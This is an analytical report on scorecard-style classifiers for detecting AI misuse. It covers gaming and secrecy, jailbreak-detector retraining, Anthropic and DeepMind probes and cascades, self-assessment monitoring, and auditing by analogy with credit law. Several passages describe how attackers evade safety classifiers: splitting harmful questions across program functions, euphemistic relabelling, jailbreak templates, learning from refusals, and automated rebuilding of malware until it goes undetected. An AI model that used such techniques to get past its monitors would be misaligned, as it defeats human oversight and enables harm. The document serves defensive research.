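
Here x is the user's true features and x′ the altered ones. The classifier's decision f is +1 if favourable and −1 if unfavourable, c is the cost of the change, and α is how much weight the user gives that cost. Moving the decision from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to the user, so no user will accept a cost above 2/α.

The Jury moves first, so it can choose a cutoff that allows for how users will respond. Suppose an operator wants to flag conversations with at least 153 points and knows that users can remove at most 40. It can set the cutoff at 113 and still catch everyone who would have scored at least 153 without altering their conversation. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) recounts a proof by Hardt and colleagues that the best classifier is always a threshold classifier for a certain class of cost functions. The lower cutoff hurts honest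 users who score between 113 and 153, since they have to rework their requests or accept a flag.

The remedy fails if ratings are too easy to change. If users could turn a specificity rating of 4 into the lowest rating without effort, the operator would have to lower the cutoff to −63, the score of the most ordinary conversations, and flag every conversation.

### Would secret points help?

A readable scorecard looks easier to game than a neural network. Anyone with the table can see which rows carry the most points, whereas a user facing an unknown model has to experiment.

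Unreadable models have not been safe from determined attackers. Fomin cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, all of which relied on neural networks, by adapting their attacks to the defences. Users of an AI system can also see whether it refuses and usually try again, while a loan applicant gets few decisions to learn from.

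Hardt and colleagues assumed that the classifier is public for a similar reason. They wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem," because information may leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), which quotes this passage, defines the price of opacity as the classifier's error when users have to learn how it works, minus its error when they can see it. Secrecy can increase the error because an operator that keeps its classifier secret may no longer be able to predict how users will respond.

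*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines users who can't see the current classifier and rely on a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the classifier can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is higher when users give more weight to older classifiers. If γ is 0.9, the factor is ten.

These results may not apply to people who want to do harm. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) explains that revealing its random choices can help a learner whose interests partly align with those of users, but that hiding them works better in a purely adversarial setting. A loan applicant who knows the card may start paying bills on time, which the lender wants too. Someone who wants to spy on a partner has no comparable way to satisfy both themselves and the operator. The virologist does, because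 an honest researcher who knows that the card gives credit for a verified employer can avoid a false alarm by verifying theirs. Openness is therefore much easier to justify for honest users than for attackers, but the operator has to publish the same card to both.

Hikri and Rosenfeld study a compromise in which the operator announces a set of possible classifiers and privately chooses one. In their model, users change their features only if the change would work against every classifier in the set. A larger set makes gaming harder, but it also discourages people who deserve a favourable decision, so a moderate amount of secrecy works best. Hiding only the cutoff has little effect.

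This suggests publishing a misuse card's predictors and a range for each row's points while keeping the exact points secret. But the assumption about users fits a job applicant with one interview better than an attacker with many accounts, who can try something uncertain and see what happens. The experiments also used simulated users, so they don't show how real attackers would react.

### Facts that are expensive to change

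Keeping the scorecard secret matters less if most of its points depend on facts that users can't easily change. A user can reword a request in seconds but needs two years to build an account with a clean two-year history, unless they can buy or steal one.

Attackers can often replace banned accounts quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported regions covert access to its models. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. In another case, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Account age is therefore a weaker predictor when stolen and fake accounts are easy to get. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require signals about accounts and institutions as well as classifiers.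 Institutional verification is probably harder to fake than account age.

### Refitting every week

The operator can also refit the scorecard faster than users adapt. Hardt and colleagues assume that the operator knows how difficult each change is for the user. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) drops that assumption and treats learning as a repeated process in which the operator sets a classifier, observes how users respond and adjusts it.

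In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that frequent refits work. They collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones from February to December 2023, then trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own labels reduced the average share missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining on human labels.

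The setting was easier for the detector than real traffic would be. The researchers assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector, and they simulated much of the timeline from votes on a website that listed jailbreaks. Jailbreaks also made up about one in six prompts. If harm were as rare as in the invented traffic, most of the detector's harmful labels would be false, and retraining on them would mostly reinforce its mistakes. An operator that refits a scorecard every week would therefore still need people to confirm the new cases.

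Self-labelling also fails when an attack looks nothing like earlier ones. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that checks what a suspicious prompt does. It separates the jailbreak from the harmful question, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, and counts how many kinds of harmful answer a language model gives. This detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector missed. Its predictor is very hard for an attacker to change, because a jailbreak that no longer produces harmful answers is useless.

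Attackers can also automate their updates. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. That loop targeted antivirus software, but someone could build a similar one against a misuse classifier, and weekly refits might then be too slow.

### How misuse changed within months

The notable cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report show how quickly new kinds of misuse appear, though not how common each kind is. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used Claude to carry out cyberattacks with little human involvement. By the following September, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including a lone political activist.

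Since November, Anthropic had also found people using Claude to write software for conventional weapons, which was a new category. One group in Yemen worked on guidance for rockets and missiles and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. The company has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. A scorecard built in 2025 might have had no row for such work, and its points for malware or pathogens would not have helped to detect it.

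Other cases would be hard for any card that scores one conversation at a time. A Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tenders for goods with both civilian and military uses, and each request looked mundane. Two researchers worked on toxins with little interference from the biology classifier, because it targets known biological weapons and they were working on new compounds that could also become medicines. Anthropic argues that a classifier that can't determine a user's intent can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

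Misuse can also move to other systems. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up when its safeguards got in the way, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model that they considered less protected. A fall in confirmed cases on one system could therefore mean that its safeguards work, that attackers have learned to evade them, or that the same people are now using another system.

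In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores from 0 to 100 to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this increase.

Guru and colleagues use an additive risk score, like a scorecard, that combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. They chose addition because multiplying the parts would give zero whenever one was missing, for instance when someone had written working malware but had no known victim. The score ranks accounts that investigators already consider malicious, so it does not test whether an additive score can find such accounts in ordinary traffic.

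The techniques changed much less than the risk. The most common ones were similar in both halves of the year, and the median account used 16 in each. The attacker with the maximum score of 100 used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many. This attacker differed from them in using software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out by itself. A card that only counted techniques would have ranked this account alongside much less dangerous ones. Refitting the card's points would not have helped until someone noticed the pattern and added a row for it.

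## How accurate simple models are beside deployed classifiers, and where a scorecard could sit

Refitting a scorecard and adding rows to it is worth the effort only if the card detects enough harmful requests. No trial of a complete misuse scorecard has been published, so the nearest evidence comes from simple models in credit and from classifiers that AI companies have built or deployed.

### Credit, where the simple model keeps up

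In credit, a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* tested both kinds on the HELOC home-equity data in 2021, averaging results over ten test splits. Most models used the predictors in two forms, as original values and as bins.

| Model | AUROC, binned | AUROC, original values |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | |
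| Single scorecard | 0.805 | |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.757 | 0.744 |

Results varied by about 0.025 between splits, so the differences among the top five are negligible. On the original values, switching from logistic regression to XGBoost added 0.011, while binning the predictors for logistic regression added 0.030. Once someone had binned the predictors sensibly, the more flexible models added almost nothing. Sudjianto and Burakov's 2025 comparison of scorecards with a constrained tree model was similarly close.

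The two-layer model in the top row is a scorecard made of smaller scorecards. It sorts the predictors into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. Each group has its own card, which produces a probability of default r_k, and a final formula combines them:

log-odds = b + Σ α_k × r_k, with no α_k below zero

These results may not carry over to conversations. Every model in the comparison used the same 23 facts about a borrower, so the opaque models had no extra information. A neural misuse classifier can process the whole conversation, while a scorecard gets only the ratings and counts from the extractor. The comparison also doesn't show how the models would perform on rare cases, because about half the borrowers in the data defaulted.

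### Anthropic's probe and classifier

The production system in Constitutional Classifiers++ is partly a simple model. Its predecessor checked prompts and replies separately, which attackers learned to exploit. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply looked harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to classifiers that read each reply together with its prompt, then looked for ways to reduce the computation this required.

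Their final system works in three steps:

1. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of Claude's activations while the model writes its reply, and smooths the result over neighbouring tokens.
2. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, both in log-odds:

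final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the classifier in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, where it would have refused 0.05% of requests. They also paid red-teamers to look for ways to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

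| System | Compute, relative to predecessor | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the last system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is much less certain, because red-teamers found only one vulnerability, which is a tiny sample. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the cascade of two language models, they would have found one or none about half the time. Even at the predecessor's rate, they would have done so about 12% of the time. The count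 also depends on the definition of a serious attack, and Anthropic concedes in a post about Fable 5 that no agreed framework exists for describing a jailbreak's severity.

The last step adds two numbers, so an operator could print it as a two-row scorecard. The first step is also logistic, but its inputs are unnamed activations. A probe that reads every layer of a model with the dimensions of Google's Gemma 3 27B would have about 188,000 weights.

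In the experiments that led to this design, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe to reproduce the probabilities of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, rather than training it on simple labels. FICO similarly used a tree ensemble to set the points on its scorecards. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the probe almost matched the Haiku classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Two language-model classifiers made more similar mistakes, and combining them helped less.

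### DeepMind's probes against Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes for cyberattack requests with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. The table's last column is their weighted average of all the error rates, including some not shown.

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts flagged | Security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Weighted error |
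|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.09% | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.71% | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.71% | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.50% | 11.37% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 11.41% | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 6.18% |

The selected probe is comparable to the two larger Gemini models and costs over 10,000 times less to run. However, it passes the activations through a small neural network and gives some tokens more weight than others, so it is not a simple weighted sum. The plain linear probe is the closest of the five to a scorecard, but its error is three times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that error comes from averaging over long prompts, which dilutes a harmful request. A linear probe that takes the highest moving average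 instead missed 2.95% of known jailbreaks but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Anthropic's linear probe did much better against the language model it was compared with than DeepMind's probes did. One likely reason is that it uses all the model's layers, while DeepMind's probes each use one. Cunningham and colleagues found that accuracy dropped steadily as they removed layers. A weighted sum can apparently do well if it has enough informative inputs, but a scorecard with ten rows may have too few.

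Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade in which the probe decides the clear cases in both directions and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy may be due to chance, but the cascade does use less compute than running Flash on every case.

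### General models against specialised ones

AI companies rarely let outsiders test their classifiers, but some classifier products are open to anyone. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five of these products with general language models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. The test had 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreaks, such as role-play templates or encoded text.

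| System | Plain harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (NVIDIA) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (ProtectAI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's own summary seems to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped. The order here agrees with its breakdown by type of harm.)

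LLM Guard caught most of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain requests for the same harmful information. It had apparently learned to recognize the form of a jailbreak rather than the harm in a request. A forum post on the study, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, adds that some products flag any question inside a jailbreak template, even one about making hot chocolate. NeMo, which did best of the five, works by giving an older general model, GPT-3.5, an elaborate prompt.

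The models are old, the test used single messages, and GPT-4 made the first draft of the labels, which may have helped its score. Still, the general models all ranked above the specialised products on the combined measure. This suggests that the choice of extractor matters for a scorecard. A card whose rows count encoded text and role-play phrases would probably fail in the same way as LLM Guard. A card that adds up a strong language model's ratings could benefit from that model's general understanding, even though the addition is simple.

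GPT-4 is also far from accurate enough to block requests by itself. On the ten million invented conversations, it would wrongly flag 1.5% of the harmless ones, or about 150,000, while catching about 870 harmful requests.

### A small model that keeps pace

One result seems to point the other way. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter classifier that reads a text once and outputs a verdict. It averaged an F1 of 82.9 on public benchmarks. Two versions of GuardReasoner, a larger language model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, averaged 82.1 and 82.5. The smaller version needs about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard.

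Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model with and without reasoning to isolate its effect. F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had a guard rewrite its reasoning from scratch, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. The written reasoning may therefore justify the verdict more than cause it, so an operator should be careful about offering it as an explanation in place of a scorecard's points.

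This is compatible with Mariaccia and colleagues' findings, because LeanGuard was trained on 127,465 labelled examples and compared with other specialised guards, not with the strongest general models. Na also suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. LeanGuard is small for a language model, but its 395 million weights are still too many for a person to read. If a model can classify a prompt accurately in one pass, it might also be able to rate operational specificity in one pass, and the scorecard's extractor would then need much less compute. Na tested only verdicts, so this is a guess.

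### Claude assesses its own conversations

The latest of these systems uses the monitored model to assess its own conversations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

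At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment with Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement with another language model, so they don't count any harm that both missed. If these figures held for the invented traffic, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct.

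*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the added computation is under 2%. Among four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations at a 1% false positive rate and the largest 96%, which fits the bitter lesson. When the researchers left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many cases of the missing kind. A scorecard without a row for fraud would not have this ability.

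Self-assessment did poorly at blocking attacks as they happened. According to 凤凰网, it would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers who see a block can work out which wording to change. Anthropic instead uses self-assessment after the fact, grouping the flags by organisation every night and sending the worst cases to its safety team.

Claude's answers here are close to a scorecard's inputs. The type of harm, the priority and the refusal each take a named value from a short list, and a company has shown that it can afford to collect these values for all traffic. The obvious risk is leakage, because one model produces all the values at once.

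### A scorecard as the only gate

Letting a scorecard alone decide which requests to refuse is the most transparent arrangement, but it demands the most accuracy.

Suppose the operator lets the scorecard flag 5,000 of the ten million conversations, or 0.05%, the same share that Anthropic's system flags. If the scores of harmful and benign conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a scorecard with an AUROC of 0.806, equal to that of the best credit model above, would find about 20 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. It would need an AUROC of about 0.998 to find 800.

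Good language-model ratings would beat 0.806, but nothing published suggests that adding ten of them together would reach 0.998. The card would also miss anything the extractor's questions didn't cover. As with self-assessment, users could learn from each refusal how to get past the card, though nobody has measured how quickly. On this evidence, using a scorecard as the only gate would be a mistake, except perhaps for a narrow kind of harm where the operator can tolerate many false alarms.

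### As the first stage of a cascade

The first stage of a cascade can be much less accurate. At Anthropic's escalation rate of 5.5%, the credit-grade scorecard would escalate about 35% of the harmful conversations. That is better than 2%, but the other 65% would never reach the second classifier.

In an earlier study of such cascades, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that using a probe as the first stage could cut computing costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. They also warn that an attacker can avoid the strong second stage by fooling the weak first one, and they had not tested their system against people trying to do this.

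The other obstacle is computation, because the first stage has to process everything. A probe needs about 377,000 operations per token on a model the size of Gemma 3 27B. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter language model supplying the ratings would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. A scorecard could avoid that computation by using only word counts and account records, but it would then be easy to evade. Ratings from self-assessment would take little enough computation, but they arrive after the reply, so they could only influence how the system treats the user's next message.

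A more promising option is to run the card beside the probe and escalate a conversation if either one flags it. That way, the card can't remove anything the probe would have caught. If the card escalated another 0.5% of traffic, the second classifier would have to process 50,000 more conversations, or about 9% more. Microsoft's monotone models proved useful in Defender in this way, by catching malware that the other models missed. No one has tested whether a card would catch anything a probe misses, but an operator could find out simply by running one in the background for a month.

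### As the last step

An operator that already has several classifiers could use a scorecard to combine their scores. Anthropic's system does this with two scores, one from a probe and one from a classifier, and no bins. Suppose the probe gives a conversation log-odds of 3 and the classifier gives −2. Their weighted sum is 0.75, or about 22 points on the scale where 20 points double the odds. The probe contributes 48 points and the classifier −26, so a reviewer can see at once that the two disagree.

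The operator could add rows for facts that neither score covers, such as a verified employer or earlier confirmed violations. The two-layer credit model is a precedent for this, and its extra layer did not reduce accuracy on the HELOC data. The card would also need few harmful examples, because it has only a few weights to fit. This matters most for harms with perhaps 20 known cases, such as biological weapons.

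The weights would need care. Anthropic's two weights add up to one, so the final score is an average. If both classifiers give log-odds of 4, the score is also 4, although two sources that agree should usually make the operator more confident than one. This doesn't matter if the system only compares the score with a threshold, but the builder of a card meant to show the odds of harm would have to fit and calibrate the weights on their own data. In the experiments behind the design, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the same data they used to test the combination, which makes its results look slightly better than they should. Equal weights did almost as well, so the exact values are probably not critical.

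The operator loses most of the readability, because the card would show that the probe contributed 48 points but not why the probe's score was high. This position still has the strongest direct evidence, since a weighted sum already makes the final decision in a system that Anthropic has tested on real traffic. The bins and the named rows are still untested.

### Ranking accounts for review

Investigators could use a scorecard to choose which accounts to look at first, rather than to judge single conversations. A mistake would then take up some of a reviewer's time but wouldn't interrupt any user's work, and attackers would get no immediate signal that they had been noticed.

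Accounts are also easier to classify, because evidence accumulates across conversations. Suppose the ten million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 conversations each, and 100 of these accounts sent 10 harmful requests each. A classifier with self-assessment's error rates, 78% recall and 1% false positives, checks each conversation. If its errors were independent, about 99 of the 100 harmful accounts and about one harmless account would have at least five flags.

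Errors are not independent in practice, because a virologist asks about viruses every day. Suppose 500 of the harmless accounts belong to specialists whose conversations trigger a flag 30% of the time. About 380 of them would also reach five flags, so only 1 in 5 accounts on the list would be harmful, which is still far better than the 1 in 130 for single flags. A scorecard could then help separate the 99 harmful accounts from the 380 specialists using other facts, such as the type of harm, the priority ratings, the age of the account and whether the user's employer has vouched for them.

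Some evidence suggests that ranking accounts works. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's nightly grouping exposed one customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. Anthropic now offers a related service to companies whose conversations it doesn't keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a public beta that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud.

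The main drawback of ranking accounts for review is that the user already has the answers when a reviewer opens the file. Ranking therefore can't replace a gate for harms that a single good answer could enable. It would also miss someone who makes one harmful request from a new account.

A scorecard that simply counts flags would rank the largest customers as the most suspicious, because a company with 10,000 conversations a day would collect about 100 false flags. Using the share of conversations flagged would be fairer to them, but an attacker could lower that share by adding harmless conversations. Separate scorecards for small and large accounts might be a compromise, though the confirmed cases would have to be divided between them.

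Nobody seems to have published a comparison between a scorecard and the simplest alternative, sorting accounts by their number of high-priority flags. An operator could rank last month's accounts both ways, have investigators read the top 500 of each list without knowing which list an account came from, and count the confirmed cases in each. If the scorecard's list contained no more confirmed cases, its extra rows would not be worth maintaining.

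## What an auditor could check, and what stays hidden

Wherever a scorecard is used, the main reason to choose one is that people outside the company could check it. An auditor would want to make at least five checks, and each requires different records.

| Task | What the auditor needs | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a decision | The card, the cutoff and the logged predictor values | Why the extractor gave those values |
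| See why it was made | The same, plus average points for comparison | Whether the ratings are true |
| See what changed between versions | Both cards, both extractors and a fixed set of conversations | Effects on kinds of conversation missing from the set |
| Test for unequal treatment | Flag counts by language, country or other group | Groups the operator doesn't record |
| Estimate missed harm | Access to unflagged conversations | Harm that reviewers don't recognise either |

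### Reproducing a flag

Take an invented card with three predictors and a cutoff of 153 points.

| Predictor | Bin | Share of conversations | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational specificity | 0 or 1 | 90% | −63 |
| | 2 | 8% | 26 |
| | 3 | 1.8% | 81 |
| | 4 | 0.2% | 153 |
| Flags in the past 90 days | none | 95% | −19 |
| | one | 4% | 53 |
| | two or more | 1% | 93 |
| Account age | 30 days or more | 90% | −6 |
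| | under 30 days | 10% | 30 |

A user with a 12-day-old account and one earlier flag asks how to hide a program from antivirus software, and the extractor rates the request 3 for specificity. The total is 81 + 53 + 30 = 164 points, so the card flags the conversation. An auditor can confirm this in seconds, but only if the operator logged the three values at the time, because the account will be older by the audit and may have more flags.

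The rating is harder to confirm. A language model may rate the same text differently on a second run, and the operator may have retired the model since. With a rating of 2, the total would have been 109 and the system would have taken no action. The auditor therefore needs the exact version of the extractor and the question it answered, and the operator has to keep old extractors available for as long as users can dispute decisions based on them.

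The auditor also has to know that the card they are reading is the one that was in use. The operator can prove this without revealing the points. When it deploys a card, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file. The auditor later computes the hash of the card they receive and compares the two. (The file should include a long random string, since otherwise outsiders could discover the points by hashing many possible cards.)

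### Comparing two versions

This card has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations of bins, so an auditor can list every decision it could make and work out the effect of a change without running the classifier. Suppose the operator lowers the points for a rating of 4 from 153 to 140. The decision changes for only one combination, a rating of 4 from a new account with no earlier flags, which drops from 164 points to 151. If the predictors are unrelated to one another among both benign and harmful conversations, the new card would stop flagging about 1,900 benign conversations and 55 harmful ones in ten million.

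A change to the extractor doesn't appear on the card. To find its effects, the auditor has to run a fixed set of conversations through both versions and look at those whose decision changed. The same test works on a neural classifier, so the scorecard has little advantage here.

### Why this conversation?

Lenders explain a refusal with reason codes, short statements of which predictors contributed most to it. The lender compares the applicant's points for each predictor with a reference value and ranks the differences. On a misuse card,

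excess = points for this conversation − average points in a reference group

The next table does this for the flagged conversation, using two reference groups: all conversations, and those that narrowly avoided a flag by scoring 120 to 152 points. It again assumes that the predictors are unrelated.

| Predictor | Points | Average, all | Excess | Average, narrowly unflagged | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
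| Specificity rated 3 | 81 | −53 | 134 | 130 | −49 |
| One earlier flag | 53 | −15 | 68 | 4 | 49 |
| New account | 30 | −2 | 32 | −5 | 35 |

The main reason for the flag is specificity when the conversation is compared with all traffic, but the account's earlier flag when it is compared with conversations that narrowly avoided a flag. Both answers are correct. Specificity isn't a reason at all in the second comparison because most of the narrowly unflagged conversations have a specificity rating of 4, which is higher than this one's. Most of them also come from older accounts with no flags, so this account's record is worse than theirs.

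The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers American credit rules, and its *Comment for 1002.9* lets lenders compare an applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Lenders may also use any method that gives substantially similar results. An auditor would need to know which reference group an operator uses, because the operator could otherwise pick the one that gives less awkward reasons.

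The subtraction is exact, but the reason it gives can be false if the rating is wrong. In the earlier test of an extractor, only 15% of the conversations rated 4 deserved that rating. If the operator told all those users that they had asked for something ready to use, the reason would be false for 85% of them.

### What lenders must tell applicants

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the applicant the specific reasons or a notice of the right to ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, as America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out.

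Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must also be factors the system actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. A lender that scores the age of an applicant's car has to say so, even if the connection with credit is unclear. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. There is no maximum number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

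The lenders' rule also covers decisions made in two stages. If an applicant's score is borderline and an employee then refuses the loan, the lender must give reasons from both stages. A cascade works much like this when a scorecard escalates a conversation and a neural classifier then refuses it. Under the same rule, the operator would have to explain the neural classifier's decision too, so a readable scorecard would not be enough.

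Congress wanted refused applicants to learn where they fell short, according to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) adds that reasons help people correct mistakes in the lender's information, and that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's law library entry on it, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The regulation that the circular interpreted was not withdrawn with it, and the commentary makes no exception for complicated models.

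### Unequal treatment and missed harm

The rules on discrimination in lending have changed more. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that, from 21 July 2026, Regulation B no longer refers to an "effects test". Under this test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that harmed a protected group without a legitimate business reason. Two organisations sued over the change on 29 October, according to a press release from a group that represents them (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026), and the courts may yet reverse it.

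These rules don't apply to misuse classifiers, but an auditor can still test for unequal effects. This is easier when harm is rare, because almost every flag is a false alarm and the flag rate is close to the false positive rate. Suppose a card flags 0.2% of conversations in English and 0.6% of those in Arabic. At a base rate of 0.01%, harm would have to be at least 40 times as common in Arabic to explain the gap.

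The auditor can then compare how often each row gives high points in the two languages. If the specificity row is responsible, the extractor may be rating Arabic too harshly, or Arabic speakers may simply ask more specific questions. Translating a few hundred benign conversations and comparing the ratings of the originals and translations would help decide which. With an opaque classifier, the auditor could find the same gap in flags but would have no rows to trace it to.

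Adding up a calibrated card's predicted probabilities for all unflagged conversations gives the expected number of harmful ones it missed. If the operator used only the specificity rating and flagged only conversations rated 4, the sum would be 600, which is correct for the invented traffic. But if the labels missed a kind of harm, the estimate leaves out most of it. Finding that harm still takes a random review of unflagged traffic, which is as much work with a scorecard as with a neural network.

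### Guidance that stops at the language model

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces a 2011 framework. They also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

The new guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They assess the model's design, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret. An AI company could adopt these practices for a misuse scorecard, though it would have few real outcomes to compare the scorecard's outputs with.

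The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. It also leaves out generative AI, so if a bank used a scorecard with a language model as the extractor, the guidance would cover the logistic regression but not the language model, which probably needs more checking. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative ones.

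### Highlighted words

Other classifiers are designed to be explainable without a scorecard. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) trains a small language model to both classify a prompt as safe or unsafe and mark the words that justify the verdict.

Existing datasets don't label the words that make a prompt unsafe, so the researchers got these labels from GPT-4o-mini. They asked it why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe, and had it list the relevant words each time. One of the two questions always rests on a false assumption. They kept a word only if it appeared in both answers and the model had rejected the false assumption and accepted the true one.

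The largest version has 304 million parameters and classifies prompts about as well as much bigger guards. On the dataset AEGIS2.0 its F1 was 87.5, against 86.8 for a guard with 8 billion parameters. The words it marked had an F1 of 79.6, compared with 45.9 for SHAP, a standard method for estimating how much each word contributed to a model's decision. Both word scores measure agreement with labels made by the same GPT-4o-mini procedure that the guard had learned to imitate. SHAP had no such training, so the guard's higher score doesn't show that its marked words are more faithful to the model's decision.

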